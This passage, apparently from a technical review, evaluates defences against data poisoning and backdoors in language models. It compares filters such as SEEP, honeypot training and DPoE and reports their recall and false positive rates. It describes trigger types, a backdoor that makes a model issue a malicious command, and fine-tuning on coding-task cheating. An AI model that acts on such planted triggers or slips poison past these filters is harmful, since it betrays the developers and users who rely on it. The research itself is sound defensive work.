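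This calculation uses assumed error rates. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tried an overfitting-based filter on their poisoned corpora, so their experiments don't show what recall or false positive rate such a filter would achieve at this scale.

### Why fine-tuning data is the better case

Fine-tuning sets are small, and models often train on them several times. Hu and colleagues trained on about 144,000 fine-tuning examples for five epochs, which is enough passes to record how the loss on each example changes. Fine-tuning their largest model took about 62 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,700 for pretraining. A defender could train several scoring models on data of this size.

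The numbers are also more favourable than in the corpus example. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags about 238 poisoned examples and 998 clean ones. Precision is 19%, even though the false positive rate is ten times as high. One person could review all the flagged examples in a few days.

Filtering fine-tuning data can't remove a backdoor that the model learned in pretraining. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on entirely clean data made the backdoor more effective. Before fine-tuning, the largest model gave the malicious command for an average of 30% of triggered prompts, and for only 1.3% in one of three runs. After fine-tuning, the average was 92%. The model probably had to learn the conversation format before it could act on what it had learned about the trigger.

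Checking each source of fine-tuning data separately can fail too. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, all with a prompt that encouraged cheating. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before fine-tuning. When they mixed in clean examples with a normal prompt, so that 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% when the encouraging prompt was present. Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples can associate the behaviour with the task in general, while adding clean examples of the same task without the encouraging prompt leads it to associate the behaviour with that prompt.

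This could be a problem for methods such as HARVEY and Confusion Training, which concentrate the suspected poison in later rounds and remove the contrast with clean data. But Clarke and colleagues used small models and datasets built for the purpose, and measured behaviour rather than the loss on individual samples. Until someone tests this, it is safer to score samples with a model that has trained on the full mixture.

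### Detectors for text classifiers

Most tests of shortcut-based defences on text use classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Image methods transfer most directly to these tasks because the model assigns one of a fixed set of labels, as in image classification. Common triggers are rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure, or a learned pattern of synonyms.

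Early-loss isolation gives erratic results even in this setting. *SEEP*, which finds suspect samples from changes in confidence during training, includes a test of ABL on four datasets with 20% of the data poisoned. On a set of offensive tweets, all four attacks still succeeded at least 95% of the time. On news articles, ABL completely stopped the synonym and sentence-structure attacks, but the rare-word and fixed-sentence attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time. One would expect the opposite, since rare words and fixed sentences are the simplest triggers to learn.

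*Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that a pretrained model first learns the real task during fine-tuning and picks up the backdoor only later, when it begins to overfit. An image classifier trained from scratch usually learns the backdoor first. The pretrained model's existing knowledge may partly explain the difference. Tang and colleagues get the backdoor to show up first by using the model's lowest layers, which represent words and phrases but little of a text's overall meaning.

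Their defence attaches a small classifier, the honeypot, to the output of the first layer. The honeypot trains with the loss

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability of the sample's label and q is 0.5. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. A sample with p at 0.99 keeps almost its full influence, while one with p at 0.25 keeps half. The honeypot therefore concentrates on samples that it already finds easy, most of which are poisoned.

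The main model trains alongside the honeypot. For each sample, the defence divides the honeypot's loss by the main model's recent average loss and ignores the sample if the ratio is below 0.1. A review with the trigger might have a honeypot loss of 0.01 against an average of 0.6, a ratio of 0.017, so the main model doesn't learn from it. With a 5% poison rate on film reviews, attack success fell from 100% to about 7% when the trigger was a rare word or fixed sentence, and to 21–23% when it was biblical style or sentence structure. Accuracy fell by about one or two percentage points.

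Tang and colleagues' tests of the cut-off show the same trade-off, though they don't report recall or a false positive rate. At a cut-off of 0.05, more poisoned samples got through and the rare-word attack succeeded 35% of the time. At 0.8, the main model ignored so many clean reviews that its accuracy fell to 67%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. Cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.2 both worked well.

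Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, also pair a shallow model with a main model, but combine their predictions during training. If b is the shallow model's probabilities and p is the main model's, the combined prediction is

softmax(log p + β log b)

where β sets the shallow model's influence. Suppose there are two classes, β is 1, the main model is undecided, and the shallow model gives the label a probability of 0.99 because it has recognised the trigger. The combined probability is then 0.99 and the loss is 0.01, so the main model has almost nothing left to learn from that sample. After training, the defender discards the shallow model. The method, called denoised product of experts (DPoE), adds techniques for learning from false labels, because some poisoned samples still influence the main model.

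On film reviews, one version of DPoE reduced attack success from at least 95% to 6% when the trigger was rare words, 13% when it was a fixed sentence and 23% when it was a sentence structure. These rates are lower than those of a model trained only on clean data, which misclassifies some triggered reviews even though it has no backdoor. DPoE also worked on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Liu and colleagues give no recall or false positive rate for DPoE, which removes no samples from the dataset.

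SEEP does filter the data, and its published error rates allow a direct comparison with image filters. It works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the suspect data for three epochs and average 1/(1 − p) for each sample over the epochs, where p is the probability of its label.
2. Take the 1% of samples with the highest averages as seeds.
3. Add the five nearest neighbours of each seed, judged by the model's last hidden layer, then the neighbours of those samples, and so on.
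4. Stop when the new samples lie too far from the region where the seeds are dense.

The score in the first step is 10 when p is 0.9 and 1,000 when p is 0.999, so it separates extreme confidence from ordinary high confidence. That separation matters because a few clean samples among the seeds can draw in many clean neighbours. Choosing the seeds by a plain average of p instead raised the false positive rate for the synonym attack on one dataset from 0.5% to 88%.

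The table gives averages over four attacks at a 20% poison rate. Both precision columns are calculated from the published rates, and the last one assumes those rates would stay the same at a 1% poison rate.

| Dataset | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 20% poison | Precision at 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 97.6% | 3.0% | 89% | 25% |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 98.3% | 5.9% | 81% | 14% |
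| News topics (AG News) | 99.7% | 13.4% | 65% | 7% |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 99.5% | 0.4% | 98% | 73% |

Recall is as good as that of the best image filters, but the false positive rate varies greatly between datasets. SEEP's evaluation gives only the attack success rate for lower poison rates. With 1% of the film reviews poisoned, the synonym attack succeeded 26% of the time after filtering, compared with 84% without a defence and 22% for a model trained without poisoned data.

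None of these three papers tests its method on open-ended answers or on pretraining data. SEEP's largest training set had 108,000 texts, about a thousandth of the corpus in the example above. Liu and colleagues say that extending DPoE to text generation would require "non-trivial" changes. A defender could instead ask another language model to look for poison in the data, but Zhang found that such auditors reached only 4.5% precision, even after repeated improvements to their instructions.

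### When a filter changes prompts instead of deleting data

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) measure the two kinds of filtering error separately. They fine-tuned language models on data in which most examples showed both a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as French answers written entirely in capitals. Deleting every example with the unwanted trait would have left only 5% of the data.

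Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to each training example that asks for the unwanted trait. If the trait is writing in capitals, for example, the model learns to write in capitals when asked, and developers leave the instruction out when they use the model. A newer version adds the instruction only to suspect examples. Examples that a filter judges to be clean get a variety of ordinary prompts and appear more often in training.

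Dymkiewicz and colleagues imitated missed samples by putting responses with the unwanted trait into the supposedly clean group. The unwanted trait then appeared much more often under ordinary prompts, on average across six pairs of traits. They imitated false positives by replacing up to half of the responses in the suspect group with clean ones, which had comparatively little effect.

The difference follows partly from the design. A missed example directly trains the model to write in capitals without being asked, and training repeats it about five times as often as its share of the data would warrant. A wrongly flagged example still trains the model to write French, because the method keeps the example and changes its prompt. This supports a loose cut-off for a defender who also keeps flagged examples and changes their prompts, but it doesn't show that false positives do little harm when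 a filter deletes them. In the same study, models trained on only the 5% of clean examples retained much less of the wanted trait.
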